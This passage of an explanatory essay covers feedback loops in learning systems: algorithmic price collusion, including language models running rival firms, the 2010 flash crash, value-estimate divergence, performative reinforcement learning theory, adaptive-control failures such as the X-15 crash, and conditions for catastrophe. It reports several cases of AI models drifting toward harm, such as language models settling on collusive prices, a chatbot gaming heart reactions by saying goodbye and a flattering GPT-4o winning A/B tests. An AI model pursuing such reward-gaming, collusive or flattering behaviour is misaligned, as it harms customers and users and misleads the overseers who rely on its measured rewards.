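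But training in simulation may not transfer well. When trained sellers were paired with new partners, the profit figure fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the sellers adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, and the sellers' price premium fell by 80%. A program that charges high prices with its training partner may therefore price competitively against a new one if its learning is switched off, but may return to high prices if it keeps learning.

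*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a more advanced type of algorithm in the same simulated market. In some runs, it learned collusive pricing much faster, which weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn.

The market is also simpler than most real ones. When a competitor entered and left at random, the profit figure fell below 60%. The number of available prices matters too, but estimates of its effect differ. With 100 prices, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit figure of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods and found that prices rose only 24% of the way to the monopoly level, compared with 64% with 15 prices. More prices leave more combinations to explore, so part of the difference may come from how long the sellers trained.

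### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station understand its own customers, a single adopter should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the programs affected competition between the stations.

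According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the rise took a couple of years, about as long as human-run petrol stations took to coordinate in an earlier study. A rise this slow is consistent with software that learns, but also with managers gradually adjusting fixed rules. The researchers couldn't see how the software worked, and they had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used it. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning did so.

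### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. Lee describes an earlier experiment by Fish and others, who put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market and told it to maximize long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, although small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far they rose. The models' written plans often mentioned price wars as a concern.

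Lee then tested four inexpensive models in four-firm markets that each lasted 200 periods. When the same model ran all four firms, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to push up prices in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when competing with them, because they priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The seller that raised prices therefore did not profit most, which complicates any rule that blames whichever seller moved first.

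Each of these models saw a table of the last 20 periods and its own short notes, but was not trained during the experiments. The experiments show what an existing model might do when a firm deploys it, but not how its behavior would change if the firm retrained it on the profits.

Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices, using the models' profits as the reward, and the result depended on the training partner. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than the monopoly price and earned little. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup close to the competitive level. Against a program that copied the model's last price, it learned to keep prices near the monopoly level but never learned to punish a price cut. Against a program that sometimes undercut it, it could learn to match the cuts.

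Pairs of models trained in either of these last two ways could earn the same high profits. But only those trained against the undercutting program could enforce high prices, and only in four of nine training runs. A company or regulator looking only at profits could not tell the two kinds of model apart.

### What the law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and sellers like these make none. Recent legal action in the United States has mostly concerned firms that share software or data. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict how RealPage, whose software recommends rents, uses competing landlords' private data. A month earlier, New York had banned landlords from coordinating rents through software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that several firms use and that draws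 on competitors' data. It prohibits using the software as part of a conspiracy or coercing a firm into adopting the recommended price.

These measures could apply to a vendor that collects private data from rival landlords. They are less suited to cases where two firms run separate programs that only track each other's public prices. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that the law's focus on overt communication misses how learning programs coordinate, since adapting to a rival's behavior already involves an exchange of information. But it argues against banning all such exchange, because that would ban ordinary learning too.

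Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that an audit can miss collusion if the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, because a collusive price can look like a competitive price for a firm with higher costs.

### The flash crash

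In financial markets, programs can interact thousands of times before anyone notices a problem. On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, which is listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

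The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the volume doubled, it would try to sell 9,000, even if the increase came from traders hurrying to get out of a falling market.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Trading then paused automatically for five seconds, after which the futures price stabilized and began to recover. But the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds. In a 20-minute period, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the period began. Most prices were back to normal soon after 3 p.m.

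Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of individual futures trades and found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, did not change how they traded during the crash. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sales. Other researchers dispute parts of the official account, including how aggressively the fund's program sold.

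The selling program followed a fixed rule, and neither account attributes the crash to programs that were learning. Like the Amazon book, the crash is evidence about automated systems that react to one another. Such systems can do serious damage within minutes even when their rules have not changed, so freezing a policy is not enough to make it safe.

### Traders that learn

Reinforcement learning could also gradually make market prices less informative. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated several learning traders with private information about an asset's value. A trader who places a large order profits more from the information but also moves the price, which makes the information less profitable for all of them. Without communicating or agreeing to do so, the traders learned to hold back, and they earned more than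 they would have by competing. When traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In some markets, the traders learned to threaten more aggressive trading in response to price movements. In others, the cause was *over-pruning*, in which a learner permanently stopped placing large orders after random price movements made a few of them lose money, even though such orders were profitable on average.

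Tran and Yu found strong evidence of over-pruning in a similar simulation. Their Q-learners held back 86% as much as a cartel would. But when they forced one learner to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Short-sighted learners, which later punishment could not deter, held back even more. The effect disappeared when the learners could also calculate what other orders would have earned.

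Trading algorithms that learn don't always reduce competition. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) simulated market makers, which profit from the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. One learner, rewarded for reducing its competitor's profit, narrowed this gap and took business from that competitor. A narrower gap is good for customers, but few firms would choose reducing a competitor's profit over increasing their own.

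Unlike the fund's selling program, these traders did learn, but only in simulated markets, so the experiments can't show how common such behavior is in real ones. Real traders may also have more in common than simulated ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well even when individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. Firms that train on similar data or use the same underlying model may instead all make the same error, which a market may not withstand even if it can absorb many unrelated ones.

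## Why theory gives few guarantees

The proof that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy covers learners that, like the simulated sellers, keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation. It assumes that the environment has fixed rules and relies on several other assumptions. Deployed learning loops break these assumptions in different ways.

### Four assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires | Loops that break it |
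|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment | The same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each result | A news app changes its readers' tastes, and a seller's rivals update their prices |
| Repeated visits | The learner keeps trying every action in every situation | A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid |
| Accurate value estimates | The learner can represent the value of every situation | A ride-matching service has too many arrangements of drivers and riders to estimate each one separately |
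| Correct reward | The reward measures what the designers want | Meta's chatbot earned hearts for saying goodbye |

The proof requires only the first three conditions. If the reward is wrong, the learner still converges, but on a policy that nobody wanted.

The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A coding assistant rarely gets the same request twice, so it can't try every action in every situation. It has to apply what it learned from one request to others that look similar, which can make its estimates unstable.

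### How value estimates can run away

Three common techniques are risky in combination. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call them the *deadly triad*. *Function approximation* means calculating values from a formula or neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations, so correcting one estimate also changes others. *Bootstrapping* means correcting an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate. The simulated sellers did this when they added the current profit to 0.95 times their best estimate for the next situation. *Off-policy learning* means training on data, such as an old log, that a different policy collected and that may contain the wrong mix of situations.

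*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates the problem with two states, which here can stand for new and regular readers of a news app. Every new reader becomes a regular after one visit and stays one. The app stores a single number, w, and predicts w future clicks from a new reader and 2w from a regular. Suppose nobody ever clicks. The correct value of w is then 0, which the formula can represent. But the app trains on data from a sign-up campaign, in which 99% of the records show new readers.

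If w starts at 1, the app values a new reader at 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0 clicks now plus 0.99 × 2 for the regular that the reader will become, or 1.98. A learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap, so w rises to 1.098. But this also raises the value of a regular, and the next target is 2.17. The target has moved further than the estimate. Records of regulars pull w down, but only by 0.004 each, because their target of 1.98 is so close to their current value of 2. On average, each update multiplies w by about 1.097:

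| Updates | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 2.5 | 102 | about 10,500 |

The app now predicts thousands of clicks from readers who have never clicked. If the data had contained readers in the app's usual proportions, nearly all would have been regulars, and w would have shrunk toward 0. But w grows whenever new readers make up more than about 4% of the data.

In 1995, Leemon Baird built the best-known example of this kind, a six-state problem in which Q-learning's value estimates grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it to explain why TD-Gammon succeeded at backgammon. TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping but avoided the third ingredient, learning from a different policy's data, because it learned from games played by its current policy. The survey adds that any two of the three are safe together, which is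 slightly too reassuring. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the guarantee for learning from the current policy applies to simple linear formulas, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which such learning also diverged.

### What engineers do about it

Many successful systems use all three ingredients anyway. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) gives the example of DQN, a neural network version of Q-learning that became famous for playing Atari games.

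DQN calculates its targets from a slowly changing second copy of the network, called a *target network*. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) explains that while the target stays still, learning is an ordinary problem of fitting a curve to data, which is stable. But a target network alone would not make the news app stable. If the app fitted w fully to each frozen target and then refreshed the copy, w would still grow by a factor of about 1.94 at every refresh. Adding a penalty of λw² to the error would make w shrink instead if λ were above 0.97. The penalty does no harm here because the true value is 0, but in general it makes estimates too small.

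Other methods change the update rule itself. Baird's own remedy converges, but slowly, and needs two independent samples of what happens after each action, which a live system can rarely get. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method, TDC, that converges and is nearly as fast as the ordinary rule. The paper also extends the proof of TDC's convergence to more cases. These results mostly concern linear formulas. Many engineers keep the ordinary rule because, as *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) notes, it takes little computation, is easy to program and works well in many settings.

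Developers can also leave out one of the ingredients. The news app's bandit version does no bootstrapping, and Cursor Tab largely avoids off-policy data by training on responses to its current policy.

### When a policy changes the environment

Even a learner with perfect estimates would face an environment that responds to its policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends performative prediction to reinforcement learning. In this framework, deploying a policy π creates an environment M(π) with its own rewards and *transitions*, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. In the news app, a new policy might change both how often readers click on a story and how likely they are to return tomorrow.

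Here a performatively stable policy earns the most in the environment that it creates, while a performatively optimal one earns the most when each policy is judged in its own environment. Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single situation and two actions, which could be politics and sports. If the app shows politics a share θ of the time, the rewards are

politics: 0.5 − εθ  sports: 0.5 + εθ

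where ε (epsilon) sets how strongly readers respond. A little politics makes sports more appealing, perhaps because readers enjoy the change. Suppose ε is 0.2:

| Share of politics | Reward for politics | Reward for sports | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The optimal policy shows politics a quarter of the time. But sports has a higher reward in that policy's log, so retraining on the log would drop politics altogether and lower the average reward to 0.5. Both topics would then have the same reward, and the log would contain no evidence for changing the policy.

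Mandal and colleagues also prove that retraining settles under certain conditions. Their method subtracts a penalty from the total reward:

(λ/2) × the sum of d(s, a)²

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in situation s. The penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few situations and actions, so it changes less from one round to the next. The proof requires

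λ > 12S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of situations, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond.

This condition is very demanding. With ten situations, a discount factor of 0.9, transitions that don't respond at all and an ε_r of only 0.01, λ must exceed about 76,000. With two actions in each situation, the penalty is at least 190,000, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if no single reward is above 1. A policy trained this way would almost ignore the reward. Retraining may well settle with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

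Later work extends the framework but still needs a limit on the response. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) covers problems with too many situations to list in a table, as long as they have a linear structure. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allow an attacker to corrupt a fraction of the training data. The remaining error grows with the square root of that fraction, so quadrupling the fraction doubles the error.

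### Local and global stability

Real environments may respond abruptly, as the hospital's readmission rate did when the predicted risk crossed 30%, and then there may be no single stable policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines what a learner can still achieve by using a *mixture*, which means drawing a policy at random from a list at the start of each session. Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo had shown that in performative prediction, mixtures can be stable no matter how the data respond. Mandal found that this is only partly true in reinforcement learning.

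The *global gap* of a mixture measures how much a company could have gained by using some single alternative policy π′ in all the environments that its own policies created:

global gap = the largest possible average of [value of π′ in M(π) − value of π in M(π)]

The average covers the policies π in the mixture. The alternative doesn't get to change the environment.

This gap is the sum of how much better the alternative's action is in each situation, weighted by how often the alternative would reach that situation. The *local gap* is the same sum, but weighted by how often the deployed policy reaches each situation. A local gap of zero means that no slight adjustment to the policies would help on average. A larger change might still help, because it would lead to different situations.

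Mandal proves that a learner can make the local gap as small as it likes in any environment, however abruptly it responds. The method uses the multiplicative weights rule from the matching pennies example, once for each situation, with larger adjustments in situations that come up more often. After T rounds of deployment, the local gap is at most

√(S × ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²

where A is the number of actions. With ten situations, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, getting the gap down to 1, a tenth of the maximum possible reward, could take about 35,000 deployments. That is four months at MSN's rate of one update every five minutes, or 20 years at Cursor's rate of one every five hours. This is a worst case, and real loops might settle much sooner.

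The guarantee also applies to the mixture of all the policies deployed along the way, so the latest policy may not be stable by itself. To benefit from the guarantee, a company would have to keep choosing at random among thousands of old policies. Mandal lists finding smaller mixtures as an open problem.

### The survival chain

No such guarantee is possible for the global gap. Mandal proves this with an example called the *survival chain*, which Anthropic's model Fable 5 generated.

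A policy must pass H stages in a row, choosing action 1 or action 2 at each. It earns a reward of 1 at every step after that if it passes them all, and nothing if it fails any. The environment has two versions. In version A, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 succeeds with probability 1 − 2ε. In version B, the probabilities are swapped. Whichever policy the company deploys, the environment becomes the version in which that policy is less likely to pass every stage.

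Suppose there are ten stages and ε is 0.1, so the risky action gets through a stage 80% of the time. A policy that always chose action 1 would face version B and survive all ten stages 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An unpredictable policy does better. If it flips a coin at every stage, it gets through each one 90% of the time and survives all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

No policy can do better than that in the environment it creates. If y is the probability of choosing action 1 at some stage, the chances of getting through that stage are

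version A: 1 − 2ε(1 − y)  version B: 1 − 2εy

The product of these two numbers is at most (1 − ε)², which it reaches when y is one half. Over all H stages, the survival probabilities in A and B therefore multiply to at most (1 − ε)^(2H), so the smaller one, which the deployed policy always gets, is at most (1 − ε)^H.

A fixed alternative can do better because the environment doesn't respond to it. In version A, always choosing action 1 survives 100% of the time and always choosing action 2 survives 11% of the time. In version B, these rates are reversed. The two alternatives average 55% in either version, so for any mixture of deployed policies, at least one alternative survives at least 55% of the time. The deployed policies survive at most 35% of the time, which is at least 20 percentage points lower.

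The local gap can still be almost zero. Suppose half the deployed policies lean very slightly toward action 1 and so face version B, while the other half lean toward action 2 and face version A. A policy that switches to action 1 at a single stage passes that stage 80% of the time in one half of the cases and 100% in the other. The average is 90%, the same as when choosing the action by coin flip, so the switch gains nothing.

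Switching at two stages helps a little. The policy gets through both 64% of the time in version B and 100% of the time in version A. That averages 82%, compared with 81% for coin flips. Over ten stages, this advantage grows from one percentage point to 20. A learner that checks one change at a time will never find this improvement. With only one stage, the local and global gaps are the same.

The environment in this example is unusual because it always responds in the worst possible way. Most readers of a news app have no reason to do this, but a fraudster or a competitor might. Mandal shows that the same gap appears in an ordinary game with fixed rules if a second player decides which action is safe.

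Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) give a more positive result for several learners in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*. They study games in which a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its policy. If the environment's response to the players' policies is limited, these games always have a stable combination of policies, and standard methods come close to one. But averaging the policies from different rounds doesn't necessarily produce a stable combination.

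### The gap that remains

Mandal can guarantee a small global gap if the transitions never move far from some fixed reference. The measure of how far they move is ε_P, the largest total change in the probabilities of what happens next. The rewards may respond in any way at all. After enough rounds, the global gap falls to at most

γε_P / (1 − γ)³

If only the rewards respond, ε_P is 0 and the gap disappears. Responsive transitions are therefore what makes global stability so difficult.

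The guarantee is weak even for small responses. An ε_P of 0.01 means that a new policy shifts at most half a percentage point of probability from some outcomes to others. With that value and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable for a learner that sees only the results of a limited number of its own deployments. In the proof, one action among many works slightly better than the others while the policy uses it less than half the time, and slightly worse once the policy uses it more. A learner needs many trials to find an advantage this small. With the same numbers, the unavoidable gap is about 0.011. The true limit could lie anywhere between 0.011 and 9, and narrowing that range is another open problem. More data might eventually reveal which action is different, but it would not help in the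 survival chain, where the gap remains even if the learner knows everything about the environment.

### Reaching the optimal policy

Stability is a less desirable goal than optimality, as the politics and sports example showed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes the first method proved to reach a performatively optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation.

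Retraining treats the current environment as fixed. Chen and Huang's method instead tries small variations on the policy and compares the average reward of each in the environment it creates. Suppose the app has settled on showing only sports, with an average reward of 0.5. If it shows politics 5% of the time and waits for readers to respond, the average rises to 0.509. The old log could not have shown this improvement. Long A/B tests on entire markets do something similar, but they need a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

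The proof requires rewards and transitions to respond gradually and smoothly to the policy, and every policy to visit every situation often enough. The method's bonus for acting randomly must also be large compared with the environment's response. Any policy that small changes can't improve is then the best one overall. If the bonus is too small, such a policy may fall short of the best by an amount that grows with the strength of the response.

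The resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus, so it is more random than one that maximizes the reward alone. An abrupt environment like the survival chain doesn't meet the conditions at all.

### Lessons from adaptive control

Since the 1950s, engineers in the field of *adaptive control* have studied controllers that learn while operating. Much of the early interest came from aviation, and an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller on board crashed in 1967. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) write that control researchers usually expect a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, while reinforcement learning researchers judge a method by its benchmark results.

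The field's main tool is the *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far a system is from its target, similar to the energy in a swinging pendulum. If an engineer can show that the measure never increases, the system can't run out of control. By around 1980, researchers had used it to prove that several adaptive controllers would follow their targets without knowing the exact properties of the machine.

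These proofs had assumptions too. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists them for one common design. The engineer must know the delay between an action and its effect, limits on the machine's complexity, and whether a positive action pushes the output up or down. The machine must also fit the controller's model and face no outside disturbances.

### Drift and bursting

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers with valid stability proofs could become unstable if the machine had small, fast effects that the model left out, or if it faced steady disturbances. Their simulations became known as the Rohrs counterexamples. Others, including Bo Egardt, had found similar problems.

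One cause is *parameter drift*. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its settings while there is an error. If a disturbance keeps the error from reaching zero, the adjustments can keep adding up, even though no setting would remove the error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that researchers proved a setting drifts toward infinity for some disturbances and targets.

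Drift is most dangerous when the data are uninformative. Imagine a thermostat that can heat or cool a perfectly insulated room. At each step, it changes the temperature by

θ₂ × target − θ₁ × current temperature

and it learns the two settings from experience. If the target is always 20 degrees and the room is already at 20, nothing changes as long as the two settings are equal. They could both be 0.5 or both be 2.1, and the data would look the same.

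The difference appears only when something disturbs the room. With both settings at 0.5, each step halves the error. With both at 2.1, each step reverses the direction of the error and makes it 10% larger, so if someone briefly opens the door and the temperature falls by 0.1 degrees, the error reaches almost 12 degrees after 50 steps.

So the settings can drift from safe to unsafe values during a long quiet period in which the thermostat appears to work perfectly. Then a small disturbance sets off violent swings. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this *bursting* and illustrate it with a system of the same form. The swings give the controller informative data, so it finds better settings and the system settles. The drift can then start again.

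Data that vary enough to determine every setting are called *persistently exciting*. The news app's coin flips serve a similar purpose. But disturbing a system to get such data makes it perform worse, as when a thermostat keeps changing the temperature in order to learn. Vernade and colleagues compare this conflict to the one between exploring and earning reward. Many adaptive controllers avoid it by learning only what they need to follow their target, which works well under ideal conditions but leaves them open to drift.

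### Robust designs

Researchers responded to these failures by changing the learning rule in several ways. A *dead zone* stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise, which would prevent the thermostat from drifting while the room is calm. *Leakage* pulls each setting gently back toward a default value. *Projection* keeps settings within limits that engineers choose in advance. Keeping both of the thermostat's settings equal and below 1.5 would prevent it from ever reaching 2.1. Another approach keeps the old rule but requires targets that vary a lot compared with the disturbances.

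*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps a simple adaptive controller within bounds, whatever the target, for a class of omitted effects that includes those in Rohrs's counterexample.

These designs usually lose some accuracy. Leakage, for instance, pulls a setting away from its correct value as well as from dangerous ones. Engineers must also know enough about the system to choose sensible limits, which is realistic for a motor or an aircraft but much harder for a news audience.

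Guarantees are even harder to prove for deep neural networks. Most proofs for neural controllers cover only networks in which the last layer learns and the others stay fixed, because a suitable Lyapunov function is otherwise very difficult to find. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a system highly prone to bursting when its neural controller has trained extensively on a machine that then changes unexpectedly. They describe the analysis needed to guarantee such a system's behavior as an open problem.

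### Working without a proof, harmful with one

Most of these theorems give conditions that are sufficient for success, and systems often work without meeting them, so a missing guarantee doesn't mean that a system is likely to fail. DQN learned to play games despite the deadly triad, and MSN's news system raised clicks even though its readers could change. When Recht wrote in 2018 that such feedback loops "are hard to study in theory", he was describing a gap in knowledge, and evidence about how often they fail has to come from deployed systems.

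A guarantee may also cover less than it seems to. Many adaptive control proofs show only how a system behaves eventually, or that an error stays below some limit. The system can do a lot of damage before it settles, and the limit could be higher than the machine can withstand. Some newer designs come with a proof that a quantity such as temperature never crosses a chosen safety limit.

A stable policy can also be harmful. Once the news app in the earlier example has turned its readers into committed partisans, switching back to ordinary stories would halve clicks. The partisan policy is performatively stable, so more retraining would select it again.

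## How a failure could become catastrophic

A news app that has settled on partisan stories does harm, but readers can delete it. A catastrophe would be harm that is both very large and impossible to undo, such as mass deaths, the collapse of a country's payment system, or a permanent loss of people's control over their government. A learning loop could cause one if four conditions held together:

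1. The loop pushes toward harm.
2. The harm is missing from the signals that people measure, or it shows up late.
3. The system reaches many people at once, or it controls something critical.
4. Nobody can stop the system or reverse its effects in time.

If any one of these is missing, the damage is usually limited. For example, if a harm quickly lowers the reward, training moves the system away from the behavior that caused the harm.

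The four conditions aren't independent. People can't stop a harm they haven't noticed, and a system with hundreds of millions of users is hard to switch off because many of them depend on it. If each condition held in one deployment in ten, all four would hold in only one in 10,000 if they were independent, but in one in ten if they always occurred together.

### Evidence for each condition

Feedback loops in real systems push models toward harm. Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often as its designers gave more weight to users' heart reactions. It is less certain whether such habits keep growing from one update to the next. The closest thing to a documented case in a live product is Cursor's coding model, Composer, which began to edit code less often until Cursor's engineers stopped the trend early.

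There is much better evidence that measurements miss harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o did better in OpenAI's A/B tests. Projects that adopted Cursor sped up for two months, but their code kept getting more complicated for much longer.

Wide reach matters partly because everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. About ten systems fail every day, and patients can go elsewhere. If all the hospitals share one system with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 hospitals are hit on the same day, about once every hundred days.

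Stopping a system is often easier than reversing its effects. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but this couldn't undo decisions users had already made on the flattering model's advice. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X users back to a chronological feed, the users' political opinions didn't revert. The flattering model's conversations also stay in the logs, where a later training run may use them.

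### Growth between updates

Suppose a harmful habit, such as encouraging users' reckless plans, grows by 5% with each update. At Cursor's fastest pace, one update every five hours, two weeks allow 67 updates, and

1.05⁶⁷ ≈ 26

A habit that started in 1% of conversations would reach about 26% of them within two weeks. A company that updates monthly would release at most one update in that time, so the habit would reach at most 1.05% of conversations.

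| Time between updates | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 71 minutes | 4 hours |
| 5 hours | 3 days | 10 days |
| 1 week | 14 weeks | 11 months |
| 1 month | 14 months | 4 years |

The comparison assumes that each update strengthens the habit by the same amount, however often updates happen, which is unlikely. A monthly update can draw on far more data and may change the model more, and the GPT-4o case showed that a single update can change a model's behavior substantially. Frequent updates also let a company release a fix within hours.

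The danger depends on how much the habit grows before people notice and remove it. If engineers notice the habit when it appears in 2% of conversations and take four days to remove it, updates every five hours would bring it to about 5% by then. With monthly updates, it would probably still be at 2%.

Small changes are also hard to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 1.05% from a rate of 1% takes about 312,000 conversations with each version, according to the formula Gower-Winter and Krempl used for their tests. A company that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all 67 updates.

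### The third X-15

The 1967 crash of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, shows what can happen when an adaptive system fails faster than people can respond. The aircraft was the third of three X-15s and the only one with an adaptive controller, the MH-96. The controller adjusted its own *gain*, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces to correct an error, because the plane needed a higher gain in thin air than in dense air.

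Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how it chose the gain. The controller filtered its own commands to pick out swings at about half a cycle per second, where instability usually began, and calculated

y = size of the swings − threshold

The MH-96 flight controller lowered the gain when swings exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, so the aircraft flew with the highest gain that seemed stable. Pilots generally rated the aircraft as highly as the other two X-15s or higher, and the difference was clearest during re-entry. But *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that the MH-96 also had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain.

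On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took the plane on its 65th flight. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required tests of the experiment in flight conditions, because managers didn't consider it critical to the flight.

According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the pilot then rocked the wings for a planned observation, and the rocking became two or three times as large as intended. The nose had drifted 15 degrees off course by the time the plane peaked at 266,000 feet. The control room had no display of the plane's heading, so a controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". In Barshi and colleagues' timeline, Adams reported a spin 36 seconds later.

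Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at more than four times the speed of sound. He still had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 started to oscillate and failed to lower its gain as the air grew denser. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The plane began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

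Investigators have divided the causes differently:

| | Accident board, as reported by NASA | Barshi and colleagues | Dydek and colleagues' simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | Degraded the controls and added to the pilot's workload | Set off the accident and left the pilot without reliable control | Represented by an 80% loss of control on one side, which led to a drift and a spin |
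| Pilot | Distracted, misread his display, possibly had vertigo | Probably couldn't recognize the problem, and forgot to turn off the MH-96 | Replaced by a simple automatic controller |
| MH-96 | Caused the plane to break up | Caused the plane to break up | Oscillated and prevented a recovery |

Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned maneuvers. They also blamed ground control, which saw erratic data from the plane early on and could probably have saved the flight by aborting it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise concludes that failures of the power, controls and instruments substantially influenced the pilot's decisions.

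On all these accounts, the plane was in trouble before the adaptive controller failed. The controller then turned an emergency that Adams might have survived into one that he couldn't. He was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control, about 90 seconds before the oscillation began, but he was overloaded and didn't. Barshi and colleagues think that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

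Dydek and colleagues also simulated a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same fault. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. Their simulation can't establish this, because the 80% loss of control was an assumption and their model didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

The crash meets three of the four conditions. The controller's rule pushed toward instability, the people on the ground couldn't see the heading, and 17 seconds was too little time to intervene. But it involved only one plane and one death. The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule and didn't learn from a reward, so the crash is weak evidence of how often a learned policy would fail this way.

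### Banks, markets and power plants

Financial regulators worry about a failure that spreads through many firms at once. In April 2025, *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report on AI by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that banks relying on the same few models could all misjudge the same risks, and that trading programs could respond to a shock in the same way and make it worse. The report also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. This would be auto-induced distributional shift, in which the model changes the market it trades in.

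A simple model shows how shared trading software can amplify a fall in prices. Suppose that if every trader used the same program, its sales after a 1% fall would push prices down by another 1.5%. If the program's users make up 40% of the market, the loop gain is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the original fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. At 60% of the market, the gain is 0.9 and the total fall is 10%. At 70%, the gain is 1.05 and prices keep falling until something else stops them. Regulators who had seen only the 2.5% fall might not expect wider use of the program to be so dangerous.

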